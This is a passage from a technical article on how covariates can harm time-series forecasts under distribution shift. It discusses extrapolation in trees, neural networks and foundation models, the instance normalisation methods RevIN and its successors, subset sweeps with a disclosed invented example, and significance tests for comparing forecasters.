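A single tree also can't forecast more than the largest target in its training data, since every leaf is an average of training targets. Gradient boosting, which adds up many trees, has no exact limit of this kind, but Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, found that it behaves as if it did. They trained boosted trees on many individual series, such as each buyer's monthly spending, and used them to forecast the total. The inputs for the total were far above anything in training. In 48 fitted models, the forecast of the total never exceeded 95% of the largest training target. On a public dataset of retail sales, the model underestimated the monthly total by a factor of 496. Even when the total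 was only 1.15 times the largest series, the forecast fell short by a third.

Some trees fit a small model in each leaf instead of an average. Islam and Mohammed tried linear leaves, which reduced the problem, but not consistently. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) puts a Gaussian process (a flexible curve with its own uncertainty estimate) in each leaf and uses it when an input falls outside the leaf's training data. The paper reports large gains in extrapolation tests.

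A constant forecast can be very wrong. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) describes boosted trees that set alarm thresholds for phone masts. On the worst day in the test set, one input reached 15.3, about twice its training maximum of 7.5. For two of the targets, R² over the test set was −12.46 and −113.44, meaning that squared errors were about 13 and 114 times as large as those from always predicting the test average. The paper attributes this to the out-of-range input, which is plausible, though other inputs were probably unusual on the same day.

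How a neural network extrapolates depends on its activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies. The common ReLU function sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network's output consists of straight pieces joined together. Far enough from the data there are no more joins, and the last piece continues indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of very wide two-layer networks approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. They also ran experiments with other depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, so the output becomes straight almost as soon as the input leaves that range.

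Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3 and tested them between −6 and 6. A ReLU network that keeps the slope it had at the edge of the training range gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU, an activation function common in transformers, followed the curve best over the tested range, but its output also grows in a straight line further out. At x = 200, the GELU network's output was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

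More data from the same range doesn't help outside it. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight. The network had almost the same number of joins as before, but they were better placed, and all of them helped fit the curve inside the range.

Straight-line extrapolation helps when the true relationship is straight. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network trained on a V-shaped function extends both arms almost perfectly, as long as the training data include the turning point. Electricity demand can follow such a shape, rising in both cold and hot weather, so a grid operator whose records include some hot days as well as cold ones might get good forecasts in a record heatwave. If the records covered only cold days, the network could not learn from them that demand also rises with heat.

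A network with several inputs needs varied training data to extrapolate even a linear relationship. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks learn a linear target everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always negative. They suggest that this lack of variation is one reason spurious correlations hurt extrapolation. If gas was expensive on every cold day in training, the network's forecast for a cold day with cheap gas may be wrong.

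Large networks don't always extrapolate in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and others in which the outputs of networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became more unusual. This constant was close to the single forecast that would have minimised the training error. A transformer forecaster with normalisation layers might do the same. The error is smaller than with straight-line extrapolation, but harder to notice because the forecast remains plausible.

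### Models that learn from a table of past values

Some newer forecasters don't train on the user's data. TabPFN-TS, which Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) present in *From Tables to Time*, turns a series into a table with one row per time step. Each row contains the date in several forms, any covariates and, for past steps, the target. TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, then fills in the missing targets.

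Hoo and colleagues tested how TabPFN-TS uses covariates on synthetic series with known covariate effects. They built each series by adding the effect of one or more covariates to a sum of waves, or multiplying the sum by it. The covariates followed patterns such as pulses, ramps, random walks and straight-line trends. TabPFN-TS forecast each series twice, once with the covariates and once with only the date features. For most patterns the covariates greatly reduced the error.

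Covariates that followed a straight-line trend brought little or no benefit, though they didn't make the forecasts much worse. In those series, the covariate keeps rising after the forecast begins and takes the target above its past range. The forecasts stayed within or close to that range, even though the model had been given the covariate's future values.

Hoo and colleagues think this failure comes from pretraining. TabPFN-v2's developers split each synthetic table at random into rows with known targets and rows to predict, so the answers usually lay within the range of the known targets and the model was rarely trained to predict beyond it. Random splits make forecast tests misleading for the same reason, but here the split affected what the model learned.

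TabPFN-v2.5 extrapolates better than TabPFN-v2. *TabularMath* (2026) tests models on tables generated from school mathematics problems, including rows outside the training range. On those rows, TabPFN-v2 had a median R² of −1.34, hardly better than the −1.67 from always predicting the training maximum, while TabPFN-v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76. But TabPFN-v2.5's answers outside the range were seldom exactly right, even with more rows. From the smallest to the largest of three table sizes, its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 8.2% outside the range, compared with 16.0% to 62.0% on a random split.

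*Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) points out that TabPFN-TS also largely ignores the order of the rows, so it gives last week no more weight than last year and can miss a recent change in level. The paper's model, ApolloPFN, has a similar design but encodes the order of the rows and was pretrained on synthetic series that change over time. It outperformed TabPFN-TS on several datasets with covariates, including retail sales and electricity prices.

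### When the coefficient and the range both change

Under the break-even rule derived earlier, a covariate does harm once its coefficient falls below half its training value. This rule assumes that the covariate's mean stays the same as in training. The mean may instead move by m training standard deviations while the variance stays at 1. For example, if gas cost 27 euros on average in training, with a standard deviation of 5, and costs 42 on average in the test period, then m = 3.

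The model with the covariate still makes an error of (b_te − b_tr)·x plus noise. The average of x² is now 1 + m², so the excess error is

(1 + m²)·(b_tr − b_te)²

If the coefficient hasn't changed, the covariate term adds no error, however far the covariate moves. But any error in the coefficient now applies to the whole change in the covariate's level as well as to its daily variation. When the mean has shifted by three standard deviations of that daily variation (m = 3), the same coefficient error adds ten times as much squared error as it would with no shift.

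The model without the covariate also has to deal with a new level of demand, which has moved by b_te·m. Suppose it re-estimates the level from recent data. It then misses only the variation around the new level, and its excess error is b_te², as before. With s = √(1 + m²) and a positive b_tr, the covariate does harm when

b_te < b_tr·s/(1 + s)

This threshold is 50% of b_tr at m = 0, 59% at m = 1 and 76% at m = 3. So a covariate that has lost only a quarter of its effect can do harm if it has also moved far enough. The next table repeats the earlier example, with b_tr = 0.8 and a noise variance of 1.

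| Coefficient in the test period | With the covariate, m = 0 | With the covariate, m = 3 | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.16 | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 2.60 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 7.40 | 1.00 |

The kind of harm in the first row can't occur at m = 0. If the covariate's effect grows, the model that uses the covariate underestimates how far demand has moved, while the model without it has the new level in its data. At m = 3, the covariate does harm once its coefficient exceeds about 1.46 times its training value.

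The formula assumes that the effect is linear inside and outside the range, that the covariate is independent of the other inputs, and that there are plenty of training data. It also favors the covariate-free model by assuming that this model learns the new level immediately and without error, while the other model keeps its training level. If both models re-estimate the level, or neither does, the threshold returns to one half. The extra risk therefore comes from using the covariate to predict a level that the operator could have estimated from recent demand. Many forecasters take past demand as an input, which probably puts them between these cases.

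### Foundation models and new covariate values

CovNovBench, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, tests how well foundation models forecast when a covariate takes values absent from the series' own history. It contains 88,476 series from four sources: simulated tumours under treatment, flows in German rivers, the blood pressure of intensive-care patients, and a simulated outcome for such patients. The benchmark compares a reference case, in which the covariates take no new values, with three others: a numeric covariate leaves its previous range, a patient switches to a new type of treatment, or a previously untreated patient starts treatment.

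The experiment covered six models, including TabPFN-TS and ApolloPFN, without further training. Error is measured as the root mean squared error of the forecast divided by the typical size of a one-step change in the history, so 1 means the forecast misses by about as much as the series usually moves in one step. In 52 of 54 comparisons with the reference case for the same model and dataset, the error was higher when the covariate took new values. In the other two, the difference was very small.

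Errors rose by 22% to 30% when tumour patients received doses somewhat outside their past range. When untreated patients started treatment, errors were 24 to 57 times those of the reference case.

That last comparison needs care because the patients in the reference case had already had treatment, so the two groups' histories differ in more than the novelty of the covariate. An untreated tumour may also grow smoothly, which would make its one-step changes small and inflate the scaled error. Some large errors were unavoidable, because if a treatment flag has been 0 throughout the history, nothing in the data indicates what will happen when it becomes 1.

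The river data are the most relevant for ordinary covariates. The target is the flow at one gauge, and the covariates are flows measured upstream, which the models also receive for the forecast period. Nobody sets these flows the way someone sets a dose or a price. Pan and colleagues grouped the forecasts by how far any upstream flow went beyond its past range. They called an excess normal if it was less than a tenth of that range's width, moderate if it was larger but no more than the full width, and extreme beyond that.

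| Model | Normal | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.06 | 1.90 | 5.41 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.19 | 2.17 | 7.85 |
| TabICL-v2 | 1.18 | 2.26 | 7.97 |
| ApolloPFN | 1.16 | 2.27 | 8.25 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 9.44 |
| Moirai-1.1 | 1.53 | 3.07 | 9.56 |

Every model got worse at each step. ApolloPFN's changes to TabPFN-TS's design didn't help here, although three of ApolloPFN's developers also worked on the benchmark.

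These errors don't show that the upstream flows made the forecasts worse. A flood upstream usually means a flood at the target gauge, which is hard to forecast with or without covariates, and Pan and colleagues didn't run the models without them. The covariates may have helped a great deal. All six models predicted whether the flow would rise or fall slightly better in the extreme cases than in the normal ones, with Chronos-2 improving from 53% to 60% correct. One explanation is that the models' forecasts moved in the right direction during floods but not far enough, as they would if the models stayed near their past range.

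In the treatment datasets, doctors choose treatments in response to the patient's condition, so the sickest patients often get the most treatment. A model can learn that pattern and misjudge what a planned dose will do, even when the dose is within its usual range. A weather forecast used as a covariate doesn't have this problem. In ordinary forecasting, the closest equivalent to starting a treatment is a holiday flag when the lookback window contains no holidays.

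Pan and colleagues judged whether covariate values were new only against each series' own history, so similar values may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They also ran each model once on one version of the data and reported no error bars. The benchmark shows convincingly that foundation models make larger errors when covariates take new values, but it does not establish how often the models would do better if they ignored those covariates.

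### Instance normalisation

The standard remedy for a changing level is instance normalisation. Its best-known form in forecasting is RevIN (Reversible Instance Normalization), which Kim and others introduced in 2022 and Berthelier and colleagues re-examined in 2026. For a lookback window x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the forecaster f receives

x̃ = (x − μ)/σ

and the final forecast is

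ŷ = σ·f(x̃) + μ

RevIN also multiplies x̃ by a learned number and adds another, then reverses both steps on the output.

Suppose demand averaged 1,000 megawatts in a training window, with a standard deviation of 100. Normalising with that window's mean and standard deviation turns a day at 1,100 into +1. Years later, demand averages 1,500 with a standard deviation of 150, and a day at 1,650 also becomes +1. If the model's output for the next day is 0.5, the forecast is 1,575 megawatts. Without normalisation, 1,650 might have been well outside the training range.

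After this normalisation, every window has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both the training and test periods. Normalising the covariates in the same way also removes the extra risk in the range-adjusted formula, provided that the window lies entirely after the change and the spreads of both series stay the same. The model then re-estimates the level of both series, and the break-even coefficient returns to half of b_tr. But if the gas price jumps after the window ends, the new price is still far out of range.

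For decision trees, a similar step brings the target back within range. Dividing each series by its own scale prevented the collapse that Islam and Mohammed found when forecasting totals. Seasonal differencing, in which the model forecasts the change since the same season a year earlier, also prevented it. When the model forecast several steps ahead from its own earlier forecasts, scaling roughly doubled its error, while differencing preserved its accuracy.

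Berthelier and colleagues compared RevIN with standard normalisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the training data. They used the same transformer forecaster throughout, without covariates, and averaged most results over five training runs. For one-day forecasts from a week of hourly electricity data, RevIN reduced the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93. But these test windows came from new customers as well as new dates, and customers differ widely in how much electricity they use. For customers already in the training data, the error fell from 20.56 to 8.52, which is a better guide to how much RevIN helps with change over time.

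Measuring the training error before converting the forecasts back to megawatts reduced the forecast error from 8.52 to 4.92, perhaps because doing so gives small and large customers equal weight. The learned multiplier and offset made almost no difference.

On road traffic, RevIN raised the error by 12% to 18%, depending on the window and horizon lengths. Berthelier and colleagues point out that traffic levels differ little between periods and sensors. With hardly any shift to remove, RevIN's rescaling made the training and test data less alike by their measures.

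### Why rescaling cannot repair a changed relationship

RevIN aligns only the average level and spread of the windows and leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. If households have insulated their homes and a cold day now adds half as much demand as before, a model with normalised inputs still uses the old response.

Normalisation doesn't fully solve the problem, as the temperature curve shows. Suppose the lookback window contains days around 28 degrees, with D close to 10. Normalisation gets the level about right, so the forecast no longer drops to −40. But the model learned from cold days that when temperature is one standard deviation above the window's average, demand is about one standard deviation below its own average. For a day at 31 degrees, it forecasts about 4, while the true value is about 17. Using temperature therefore still makes the forecast worse than repeating the window's average of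 10.

Kim and others hoped that the learned multiplier and offset would capture any steady difference between the lookback window and the period that follows. Berthelier and colleagues show that this works only if the difference stays the same over time. They built artificial series with a constant difference and gave the output step a separate multiplier and offset for each group of series. With good starting values, this reduced the error by 15%. This didn't work on real data, where the difference keeps changing.

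Normalisation can also remove information needed for the forecast. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal with a ceiling. For instance, a solar plant's output might be capped at 100 megawatts. If output has just risen from 20 to 40, it may well go on to 60, but if it has risen from 80 to 100, it can't rise further. The two windows are identical after normalisation, so the model produces the same normalised forecast for both. The model fails in the temperature example for the same reason, because it can't distinguish a warm day in January from one in July.

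Rescaling can even disturb a stable relationship between a covariate and the target. Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise each have a variance of 1 in training. In normalised units, each standard deviation of x then adds 0.71 standard deviations to y. If the standard deviation of x triples and the noise doesn't change, the correct figure is 0.95, but the model still uses 0.71. In the original units, it adds 0.75 to the forecast for each unit of x instead of 1.

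### Successors to RevIN

Several later methods are designed to keep the benefits of rescaling without losing the level. Dish-TS learns separate levels and scales for the input and the forecast. SAN normalises short slices of the window and predicts the mean and spread of future slices. FAN removes the strongest cycles from each window and forecasts them separately. *APT* (Li, Shao and colleagues) compared all of these with RevIN on six datasets. The table gives the mean squared errors of one transformer forecaster, iTransformer, averaged over four horizons.

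| Dataset | None | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.159 | 0.172 |
| Power transformers (ETTh1) | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.513 | 0.477 | 0.497 |
| Power transformers (ETTh2) | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.587 | 0.418 | 0.512 |
| Exchange rates | 0.783 | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| Traffic | 0.986 | 0.412 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.468 |
| Weather | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.236 |

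With this forecaster, RevIN helps on every dataset, and its successors improve on it only slightly, if at all. Results differ with other forecasters. On exchange rates, RevIN reduced the error of CATS from 0.888 to 0.401 but raised that of SparseTSF from 0.352 to 0.478. On traffic, it made almost no difference to SparseTSF.

Li and colleagues' method, APT, adds a multiplier and offset that depend on the time of day and the day of the week. It reduced the error in most combinations of forecaster and normalisation, sometimes by a lot, though with SparseTSF and RevIN on ETTh2 the error rose from 0.399 to 0.470. The calendar can restore part of the context that normalisation removes, such as whether it is a weekday morning, but not the fact that gas now costs 120 euros.

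## How to test every subset of covariates and read the results

The direct way to find out whether a covariate harms a forecaster is to train the model with and without it and compare the errors on the same days. The result can depend on which other covariates the model has. For example, the gas price may help a model that lacks temperature but add nothing to one that has it. A *subset sweep* therefore trains a model on each of the 2^k possible combinations of k covariates, including the empty one, which gives the covariate-free model.

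### Running the sweep

1. Choose the lookback, the horizon and several forecast start dates. For each start date, set aside a validation period before it and a test period after it.
2. List all 2^k subsets of the covariates.
3. For each subset and start date, choose the model's settings on the validation period, with the same number of trials for every subset.
4. Train the model with those settings several times, using a different random seed each time.
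5. Record the training, validation and test errors of every run, window by window.

Only the list of covariates should change between runs. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, argue that published comparisons often credit a model's architecture with gains that came from something else, such as calendar covariates that only one of the models received. In a sweep, the risk is crediting a covariate with a difference that came from another part of the setup. If the gas price is missing on 200 days, for example, the operator should drop those days for every subset, or the models without the gas price will train on more data.

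Adding inputs usually adds parameters too. *UniCA* (2025), a method for adding covariates to foundation models, controls for this with a covariate-free version that keeps all the extra parameters but holds the covariates' influence at zero during both training and use.

The covariates should also have the values that were available when the forecast was made. Statistical offices revise many economic series, so a GDP figure for December 2000 may have changed by the time a researcher downloads it a year later, as Rossi (2021) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*.

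Several seeds are necessary because some effects are smaller than the variation between runs. When Moretti and colleagues added calendar covariates to a simple linear forecaster of weather data, its mean squared error rose from 0.196 to 0.199, but the higher figure had a standard deviation of 0.005 over three seeds.

Results from several seeds can be combined by averaging the runs' errors or by averaging their forecasts and then computing the error. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, show that the average squared error of several runs equals the squared error of their averaged forecast plus the variance between the runs. An operator who plans to use a single model should look at the average error, while one who plans to average five models should look at the error of the averaged forecast. A covariate that mainly makes training less stable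 can raise the average error without raising the error of the averaged forecast.

Repeating the test from several start dates shows whether an effect depends on one unusual season. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month on two of its datasets, using the previous month for validation and all earlier data for training. Results from neighbouring months are not independent, because the models share most of their training data.

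The length of the training history may also affect which subsets score best. A longer history makes the estimates less noisy but includes older relationships, and Song and Ding show that changing the length can reverse the ranking of two models. A complex model may beat a simple one only at intermediate lengths, because its estimates are noisier when the history is short and outdated data can hurt it more when the history is long. Larger subsets make more complex models, so a sweep with one fixed length may favour subsets of a certain size. The operator can tune the length as well.

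With 5 seeds and 4 start dates, each subset takes 20 training runs, for a total of 640 runs with 5 covariates and 20,480 with 10. Tuning with 10 settings for each subset and start date adds another 1,280 runs for 5 covariates.

### Measuring a covariate's effect

Let E(S) be the error of the model that uses the set of covariates S. The effect of covariate j, given S, is

E(S and j) − E(S)

A negative effect means that adding covariate j to a subset reduced the error. With k covariates, j's average effect is the mean of its effects over the 2^(k−1) subsets that exclude it. Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, average the same effects but with weights that depend on subset size.

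A covariate's effect depends on the forecaster that uses it. In *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables*, Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens (2023) compared blood glucose forecasts made with and without records of meals and insulin doses. On real patients' data, adding the records lowered one network's root mean squared error by 0.08 and raised that of a larger version by 0.54. Without the records, the error was about 20.4.

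A covariate is suspect if its effect is negative on validation data from the training era but positive in the test period. The operator would have had good evidence for including it, then lost accuracy because of it. An effect that only shrinks, say from −0.20 to −0.05, is no reason to remove the covariate. If the validation period moves forward with the start date, later validation periods may already contain the change in the covariate's relationship to the target, and the effect will then fade from one start date to the next.

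The training errors help detect overfitting, because an overfitted covariate lowers the training error without lowering the validation error. Comparing them with errors on new data can also reveal what Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, call a forecast breakdown, in which a model's errors are significantly worse on new data than on the data it was fitted to. The covariate-free model may have broken down too, so judging the covariates still requires comparing the two models.

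### A worked example

Suppose the operator tests every subset of three covariates: temperature (A), the gas price (B) and the flow through the main gas pipeline (C). The numbers in this example are invented. Each error is an average over seeds and start dates, divided by the covariate-free model's error for the same period.

| Covariates | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
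| A | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| A, C | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| B, C | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| A, B, C | 0.68 | 0.97 |

On the validation data, adding any covariate helps regardless of which others are included, so the operator would choose all three. In the test period, that model scores 0.97, which is better than the covariate-free model's 1.00 but worse than the 0.92 from temperature alone or temperature with pipeline flow. An operator who compared only the three-covariate and covariate-free models would conclude that the covariates were working.

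The effects show which covariate is responsible.

| Covariate | Validation, average | Test, average | Test, added to no others | Test, added to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| B | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

B has the warning sign. It was the most useful covariate in validation and is the only harmful one in the test period.

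Many ablations only remove one covariate at a time from the full model, which gives just the last column. Here, that puts B's harm at 0.05, half its average, and makes C look like the most useful of the three covariates. But C does nothing unless B is present. Perhaps the pipeline flow only corrects how the model uses the gas price, by distinguishing high prices caused by a supply problem from those caused by cold weather.

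C's average effect hides this too, so the separate effects are worth checking before averaging them. An operator who saw that C improved the validation error by only 0.02 might drop it to simplify the model. If B stayed in, the test error would rise from 0.97 to 1.07, which is worse than using no covariates.

### Finding the cause of the harm

The sweep shows that B did harm but not why. The cause may be a relationship shift, a range shift, or overfitting to B when it was never useful. Each cause needs a different remedy, and some extra runs can help tell them apart.

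To check for overfitting, the operator can hold out blocks of time spread through the training years. They might, for example, use 70-day blocks, hold out every fifth one, and compare models with and without B on the held-out blocks. With a lookback of 28 days and a horizon of 7, each window covers 35 days, so a block contains 36 complete windows. Dropping every window that crosses a block boundary keeps training and held-out windows from sharing days. If B doesn't help even in the held-out blocks, overfitting is enough to explain its failure in the test period. If B helps in those blocks but makes forecasts worse in the test period, something changed between the training years and the test period.

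*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* includes a similar control. It trains forecasters of influenza-like illness on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and evaluates them on both held-out pre-pandemic data and data from 2021 onwards.

Held-out blocks from the same era don't catch every false relationship. If gas prices and demand just happened to rise together for five years, they did so in the held-out blocks too. For this, the operator can replace B with artificial series that have nothing to do with demand but are equally persistent from day to day. If B keeps a fraction φ of its deviation from average each day, a suitable series is

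z_t = φ·z_(t−1) + √(1 − φ²)·(fresh noise)

Repeating the comparison with perhaps 50 such series shows how much an unrelated covariate can change the validation error. If many of the series lower it by 0.20, B's gain is weak evidence that B is related to the target.

The control has to match B's persistence, as Yule's card experiments showed. Shuffling B's values would destroy that persistence and make the control too easy to pass. Shifting B by several whole years keeps both its persistence and its seasonal pattern, if the record is long enough.

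To check for range shift, the operator can split the test windows into two groups by whether B stays between its training minimum and maximum. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule, but take the range from each series' own history instead of the training period. Within each group, the operator again compares models with and without B on the same windows. If adding B makes forecasts worse only when B is out of range, range shift is the likely cause. If adding B also makes them worse when B is within range, the relationship has probably changed, although an unusual combination of inputs could have the same effect.

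The operator can also refit the models on the first half of the test period and score them on the second half. If B becomes useful again, the old model had learned an outdated relationship or its training data did not cover the new range. If B remains useless, the relationship may have disappeared, or half a test period may be too little data to learn the new one.

The table summarises the results to expect if only one cause is at work.

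| Check | Relationship shift | Range shift | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out blocks from the training years | B helps | B helps | B does not help |
| Test windows with B in range | B harms | B helps | B does not help |
| Refitting on early test data | B helps if the new relationship lasts | B helps if the early data cover the new range | B still does not help |
| Unrelated series as persistent as B | Usually less harmful than B | Usually less harmful than B | About as harmful as B |

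Real cases are often mixtures. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to divide up the change in performance. Its example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where its accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. The method compares outcomes in the two states only for the kinds of people who are common in both.

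To do this, they train a classifier to predict the probability π that an example comes from the new data rather than the old. If the two datasets are the same size, weighting the old examples by π and the new ones by 1 − π gives both the same distribution of inputs. An example that could only have come from one dataset gets a weight near zero. The difference between the two weighted errors then measures the change in P(Y | X). The rest of the change in error comes from the inputs, partly from common cases that became more frequent and partly from cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

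The same arithmetic works for a covariate's effect. In the invented example, B's average effect went from −0.20 to +0.10, a change of 0.30. Suppose that under the weighted inputs it went from −0.18 to +0.07. Then 0.25 of the change comes from the relationship and 0.05 from the inputs. The old examples should be held out from training, or overfitting will distort the result. The method also needs the periods' inputs to overlap, so it fails if demand has grown so much that the classifier can always tell the periods apart.

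Related methods give more detail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from a similar split, then searches for subgroups with large losses and the variables behind them. The user must set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss of interest in advance. In *Understanding models' forecasting performance* (2011), Rossi and Sekhposyan divide a model's performance into parts due to instability, predictive content and overfitting, and use this to study why economic models forecast exchange rates badly.

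A useful clue is available without any extra training. Let e be the covariate-free model's error on a given day and c the amount by which adding the covariate changes the forecast. The new error is e − c, so the mean squared error changes by

mean(c²) − 2·mean(e·c)

Of all the ways to rescale c, multiplying it by mean(e·c)/mean(c²) gives the smallest error. In the linear model from earlier, this ratio is b_te/b_tr, and the covariate increases the error when the ratio is below one half. The break-even rule therefore holds for any forecaster when applied to the change in the forecast. A ratio of 0.3 means the covariate still moves the forecast in the right direction, but the model reacts too strongly to it. A negative ratio means the covariate now moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

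Song and Ding use a similar decomposition to compare 14 models on financial data. When complex models did worse than simple ones, it was mainly because their forecasts were too large.

### Retraining and masking

Masking takes less compute than retraining because it requires training only one model, on all the covariates, and then hiding some of them when the model makes forecasts. It measures how much an existing model relies on a covariate, while retraining measures what the covariate adds once the model has learned to use its other inputs as well as it can. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues chose retraining for this reason.

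When covariates are correlated, masking one can greatly exaggerate its value compared with retraining the model without it. Take the earlier example, in which x has a coefficient of 0.8, its correlation with z is 0.9 and the noise has a variance of 1. While the relationship holds, the model with both covariates has an error of 1.00. Masking x by setting it to its average raises the error to 1.64, but a model retrained without x has an error of only 1.12, because z provides most of the same information.

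If x loses its effect in the test period, the errors are 1.64 with x and 1.52 after retraining without it on the old data, as calculated earlier. Masking x in the original model reduces the error to 1.00, because the coefficient of z was already correct. Masking a covariate that has lost its effect can therefore work better than retraining without it on the old data. This result depends on the model being linear. A neural network that has always received a gas price may behave unpredictably when the price is set to zero.

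Masking works well for foundation models that accept any set of covariates, since the user doesn't train them. Meyer and colleagues ran the same trained model with and without covariates. On a German electricity price task, they also shifted two covariates by up to 64 hours in either direction and shuffled their hours. Shifting a covariate tests whether the model uses its timing, which dropping it can't show.

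### Testing whether an effect is larger than chance

The usual test for comparing two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test. For a covariate, let d_t be the loss with the covariate minus the loss without it for forecast t, and let d̄ be the average over n forecasts. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the statistic as

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2·(γ₁ + … + γ_(h−1)))/n]

Here h is the number of steps ahead, γ₀ is the variance of d_t, and γ_k is the covariance between values of d_t that are k steps apart. In large samples, a test statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level.

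The covariances are needed because successive forecasts overlap. If the operator issues a seven-day forecast every day, neighbouring forecasts share six days, so one heatwave affects many values of d_t. Leaving out the covariances would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Small samples need a further correction, which multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

For 36 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, this factor is 0.68. A statistic of 2.5 falls to 1.7 and is no longer significant.

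Another way to reduce the overlap is to average the losses first. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) uses one loss for each daily forecast of 24 hourly prices. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) describes a version with one average per month, which amounts to an ordinary t-test on the monthly differences. Five runs with different seeds over the same 365 days share the same weather, so they don't count as extra observations. The operator should average their losses for each day before testing.

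Two of the four foundation models in Pan and Ezzat forecast significantly better with covariates, and the other two did not. The test was one-sided, so it could not have shown that covariates did significant harm, however large the harm. To detect harm, the operator needs a two-sided test, like the one in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025).

A covariate may make a difference even when the test result is not significant. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with a forecast that repeats the last value of the S&P 500 share index. Over 966 trading days, the networks did slightly worse, but the differences were not significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper concludes that the test period was too short to show any meaningful difference, not that the forecasts were equally good.

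As a rough example, suppose a covariate raises the average loss by 0.05 and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 365 independent days, the standard error is 0.026 and the test statistic is 1.9, just short of significance. If half of each day's deviation from the mean carries over to the next day, the standard error rises to about 0.045 and the statistic drops to 1.1. The operator would then need more than three years of test data to detect the harm reliably.

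Rossi distinguishes two kinds of test. The first checks whether a predictor would help if the model's true coefficients were known, and the second checks whether it helps with the coefficients the forecaster estimated. The earlier covariate with a true coefficient of 0.1 would help if the coefficients were known, but it made forecasts worse on average when they were estimated from 50 training observations. An operator deciding what to put in a model needs the second kind of test.

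### When the effect changes during the test period

If a covariate's coefficient falls steadily to zero, as in the earlier example, its early benefit and later harm can cancel out, and the Diebold–Mariano test would then detect no difference in accuracy. Rossi describes two tests for this situation that Giacomini and Rossi published in 2010.

The fluctuation test suits gradual changes. It calculates a statistic like the one above in a fixed-length window that moves through the test period, then takes the most extreme value. The largest of many statistics will often exceed 2 by chance, so the test uses higher critical values.

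The one-time reversal test is for sudden changes. It splits the test period at every possible date, checks for each split whether the average difference is zero both before and after it, and keeps the strongest result. The date of that split estimates when the change happened.

In Rossi's example, one model predicts the pound-dollar exchange rate from the difference in interest rates between the two countries, and the benchmark predicts no change. Over the whole sample, their mean squared errors are 0.0249 and 0.0245, and standard tests find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model forecast better than the benchmark in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. *What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) applies the same test to carbon price forecasts and finds that the advantage of models with added economic factors changes over time and tends to shrink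 at the end of 2022.

The fluctuation test can miss disturbances much shorter than its window. For example, a one-year window will dilute a disturbance that lasts three weeks. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) deals with such short disturbances.

Rossi advises against testing whether the model's coefficients have changed, because such a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. For example, a test may easily detect that a coefficient has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, but the covariate still helps under the break-even rule. A covariate's benefit can also shrink while its coefficient stays the same, because the covariate varies less than it used to.

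### Many subsets and one test period

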